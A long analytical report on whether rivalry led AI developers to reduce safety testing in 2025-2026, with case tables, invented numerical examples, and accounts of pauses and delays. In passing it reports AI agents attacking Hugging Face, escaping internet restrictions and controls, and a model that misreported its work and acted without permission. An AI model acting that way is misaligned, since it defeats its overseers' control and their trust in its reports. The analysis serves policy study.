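A company can also loosen its safety rules without citing rivals as the reason. In the same April 2025 update, OpenAI removed persuasion, the risk that AI could manipulate people's opinions, from the Preparedness Framework. Fortune described this as making mandatory disinformation tests voluntary. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. The removal immediately reduced the testing that the framework required, while the clause about rivals had no immediate effect.

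OpenAI dissolved its preparedness team, which carried out the framework, in late July 2026 and divided the work among existing teams, according to Long, in *OpenAI内部动荡加剧*, a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, said that the company's progress required stronger safeguards and that it had integrated safety more deeply into model development. According to the summary, the change was part of nearly five reorganisations that year. Rivals may have contributed to these reorganisations, but so may the internal politics of a growing company.

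For each case, the table gives separate grades for the evidence that a rival influenced the developer and the evidence that the developer did less safety work.

| Case | Did a rival's move come first? | Did the plan change afterwards? | Less safety work? | Same date anyway? | Evidence of rival's influence | Evidence of less safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Google had announced its conference | No change reported | Same tests done faster, with less time for review | Unknown | Weak | Moderate |
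| Shorter testing at OpenAI, reported April 2025 | No particular move | Gradual change over about two years | Yes, according to eight people | Unknown | Weak | Fairly strong |
| Code red and GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Yes, Gemini 3 | Yes for staff and projects, disputed for the launch date | None reported | At most 20 days later, if The Verge is right | Strong for priorities, moderate for the date | None |
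| OpenAI's mathematics effort, 2026 | Yes, a rumour | Yes, a new experiment | None reported | Probably later, if at all | Moderate, since the rumour was also technical news | None |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals' safeguards, April 2025 | A rival's release is the trigger | Only if OpenAI uses the clause | Not from the clause alone | No date involved | Strong for managers' intentions | None |
| Anthropic's policy on pausing, February 2026 | Its lead over rivals is the condition | It narrowed its promise to pause | Weaker promise, no cut shown | No date involved | Strong for managers' intentions | Weak |

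## Did rivals respond when a developer slowed down or was stopped in 2026?

A developer that hurries because of its rivals should change its plans when one of them slows down or has to withdraw a model, while a developer that hurries because its own research is so productive should carry on as before. Several developers slowed down or stopped in 2026, and what their rivals did next is the closest outsiders can get to observing the industry with less competition.

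### Why a rival might slow down or speed up

When one company stops, a developer that worries about rivals could slow down or speed up. It has more time before anyone can beat it, so it can test for longer. But the stopped company's customers may want a substitute, so the developer can also gain by launching before that company returns. Economic theory doesn't settle which to expect, because the earlier models of patent races make conflicting predictions about how companies respond when the number of competitors changes.

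Both reactions can occur in the earlier invented example, where fear of a rival and expensive delay each led to 25 days of testing. Suppose the rival has to withdraw its model early in those tests and everyone knows when it will return. Suppose also that launching while it is gone is worth 5% more to a competitor, because the rival's customers need a substitute.

| Developer | Days of testing if the rival stays | If the rival returns on day 28 | If the rival returns on day 20 |
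|---|---|---|---|
| Competes with the rival | 25 | 28 | 20 |
| Has no rival, but finds delay expensive | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The competing developer tests for three days longer in one case and five days less in the other. A researcher who averaged the two testing periods would get 24 days and might conclude that the rival made almost no difference.

If another developer speeds up or slows down in response, that is therefore some evidence of rivalry, but a developer that doesn't change its plans may still be racing. It may have set them months earlier, or it may fear other rivals as much as the one that paused. In Gan's model, even when one developer almost stops, the others slow down only partly.

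Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of racing developers would visibly change their plans after a rival's pause, and that 5% of developers that aren't racing would do so because the pause alerted them to a danger. If a developer doesn't visibly change its plans, the probability that it is racing falls only from 50% to 42%. Four such cases would lower it to 23% if they were independent, but the 2026 cases were not, because the rivals were the same few companies each time.

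### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US government used *export controls*, which restrict the technology that foreigners may receive, to order Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

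The withdrawal of Fable 5 had less to do with rivals' plans or the state of research than any other interruption in 2026. Anthropic said the government believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safety controls, and GovAI also attributes the withdrawal to export controls. A researcher could therefore treat it almost as an experiment in which an outsider removed one competitor's best product.

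The news reports of the withdrawal don't mention any rival changing its plans. A rival launch in those weeks would have been weak evidence of a response, because developers were releasing models so often. If launches came at random at the 2026 rates in Segreto's data, the chance that at least one of the six other developers would release a flagship in any 18 days was about 80%. For OpenAI alone it was about 40%.

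Eighteen days is also too short for a rival to start or stop training a model, so the withdrawal could have affected only launch dates, prices and the last weeks of testing. Rivals had little reason to change even those. Anthropic's other models remained available, so many of its customers could switch to an older Claude. Anthropic said the order resulted from "a misunderstanding" and that it was working to restore access as soon as possible. A competitor that believed this would have expected Fable 5 back soon.

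Rivals might also have become more cautious because they feared a similar government order. Anthropic argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other public models had the same capability that worried the government, and said that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". If OpenAI had postponed a launch in June, it might have done so because it felt less competitive pressure with Anthropic out of action, or because it feared receiving the next order. OpenAI's test schedules for models due that month, with the dates of any changes, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

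### The pauses from July to September

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training in the summer. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said that it had also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

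A shared cause explains the timing better than one company's influence on the other, though one may have felt freer to slow down because the other had. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He urged every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face incident "had happened to them". A company that follows this advice slows down because it has learned of a danger, and would do so even if it didn't fear losing customers.

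The scope of Anthropic's pause also supports this reading. Anthropic stopped the kinds of work in which incidents had occurred but kept launching products. It released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to 9to5Mac, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra two days later. If Anthropic had paused because competition had weakened, it could just as well have delayed that launch.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gives one reason for slowing down that would apply even to a developer with no rivals. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. Current models, he writes, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well, so an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

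In his plan, Anthropic commits on its own only to the outside evaluators. Limits on the rate of progress come in the second step, which requires developers in democratic countries to act together, and the third step requires governments to coordinate with China and other authoritarian states. He says that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which implies that a developer that slowed down alone would lose some of that advantage. This is evidence that rivals make Anthropic less willing to slow down, though it comes from a company that would also benefit if its competitors slowed.

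Rivals responded quickly to the essay. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman promised to admit evaluators at OpenAI too. Musk said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support. President Trump refused to slow down and said that "whoever wins AI wins".

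Altman's promise is the clearest case in 2026 of one developer matching another's restraint. It fits Amodei's "race to the top" because it added a safety measure without slowing any research. But Altman said pacing had been a major subject inside OpenAI for weeks, so the company may already have been close to the decision.

Mowshowitz later judged that the labs had not given evaluators full employee-like access, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. Rivalry helped to spread the commitment, but it may also have weakened it, since a developer without competitors would have much less to hide.

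Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic slowed its product releases after the essay. Both launched new models on 22 September, ten days after it appeared. Later that month OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again after one of its agents got past the company's internet restrictions.

### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It was less honest with users about what it had done and sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission. OpenAI said this decision was separate from the training pause, and Altman described it as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users.

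If Altman is right, a monopolist would have made the same decision, because customers dislike software that misleads them about its work. A race would have pushed OpenAI towards releasing the model anyway, and OpenAI resisted whatever pressure there was. It gave up little by doing so, however, since it had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier and hoped to build later GPT-6 models by training the same underlying model further.

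Mowshowitz thought that the cancellation left Anthropic ahead and proposed that it hold back in return. He suggested that Anthropic release the small Claude Haiku 5.5 and then no new top model until the end of the year, unless OpenAI upgraded its own models or another company caught up. Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 in October, then Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. This was sooner than he had hoped, although Google had begun releasing its Gemini 4 models by then and may have counted as catching up.

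Competition law would give a company good reason not to announce that it had postponed a launch because a rival had done so, which makes such reactions hard to observe. Mowshowitz cited legal concerns as his reason for not asking for a public commitment, and Amodei writes that some forms of coordination between developers are legally difficult without government support.

Developers can talk more openly about rules that cover everyone. When Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards, OpenAI replied that it was open to state policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint body to set safety standards, which they hoped to form by early 2027. A developer that feared falling behind would prefer common rules to stopping alone, but almost any company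 facing a lawsuit would have the same preference.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that he wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the decision. If he is not satisfied with progress by January, he will extend the delay.

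Besides delaying pretraining, Anthropic is moving over 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment, security and monitoring, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei says they will recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes him as calling the delays costly.

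Rivals could have learned of the training delay five weeks before the essay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already disclosed in its share prospectus of 26 October that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining for more than a month. An event study should therefore start on that date.

Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, 23 days after the prospectus. It was the last of four Gemini 4 models released since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The series had started before the prospectus, and Google had probably trained most of Neon by then. The release is evidence that Google did not hold back a nearly finished model because Anthropic had delayed an unfinished one. Few companies would, so this is a weak test of whether Google would respond to the delay. Google also had its own reason to hurry. Logan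 Kilpatrick, who works there, said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement".

OpenAI responded with two proposals for the whole industry, neither of which committed it to delaying a model. On 22 November it proposed shared capability thresholds. On 30 November, the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published a statement that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment. According to Tech Trenches, the statement sets no numerical threshold, timeline or means of enforcement. OpenAI must have prepared it before the essay appeared, so it was not a reply to the essay, though it could have been a reply to the prospectus. OpenAI and Google had kept up frequent updates when Rojas wrote on 3 December, but three days after the essay was too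 soon to judge a response to it.

Sceptics think Anthropic's announcement served other purposes. Its shares began trading on 19 November, and Tech Trenches notes that the company described the same delay to investors as a risk and, after the listing, to the public as safety leadership. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when training begins. Tech Trenches still believes Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

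The shares rose 15.9% the day the essay came out, but index funds had to buy them that day because the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its indexes. The rise is therefore poor evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* alleges that pacing would protect large companies from newcomers. It reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, a cost that a small competitor could hardly match. A company that wanted this protection would support a common rule even if competition had never made it hurry, so its support would be weaker evidence of racing than it first appears.

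How much Anthropic would slow down under a common rule also depends on which proposal it would accept in practice. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic circulated a draft bill in October that would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. In his second essay, Amodei goes much further and calls for the power to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards.

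### Can a developer afford to slow down alone?

Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote under the employees' letter that no company would stop alone. Anthropic's six-week delay counts against that claim. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

Anthropic had held back for longer earlier in the year. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had withheld Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Those four months are longer than a company's average recent lead on Epoch's index. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro during that time. But rivals may not have known at first that Anthropic had a model to hold back, in which case they couldn't have slowed down in response.

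These delays are consistent with a race. A company can postpone a model by six weeks and still be racing if it would have waited six months without rivals. Anthropic's rules require it to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on making future models more capable, but Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. The gap of 46 to 76 days roughly measures how much more delay he would accept if his competitors had to accept it too. It may overstate the effect of rivals, because he describes the 14 days as an experiment and a company may start an experiment cautiously.

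Anthropic was also in a good position to wait. Karpf wrote in September that it was winning the AI race. A delay by the leader is what one would expect from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model and from Anthropic's own policy on pausing. A slowdown by a company that was behind, with no incident to explain it, would be much stronger evidence against racing. OpenAI may have been behind when it paused in September and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but its agents had repeatedly escaped its controls, so it had legal and political reasons to stop.

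The delay is also small compared with Anthropic's acceleration. ABC News reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Tech Trenches, the range was 1.3 to 3 times, and METR attributed about 80% of the increase to Anthropic's own use of AI. At twice its former speed, Anthropic would make about 77% more progress in a year than before, even if the whole company had stopped work for six weeks. These estimates support the view that technical opportunity was the main reason for the acceleration, although rivalry may have influenced how much Anthropic spent on using AI for research.

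Amodei won't go further because he considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable." He thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Only the first of these reasons depends on rivals.

Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. If Amodei said yes, rivals would be the main reason Anthropic keeps building. Mowshowitz presumes he would say no, in which case the expected benefits and Amodei's confidence in safety would be enough to keep the company building even without rivals.
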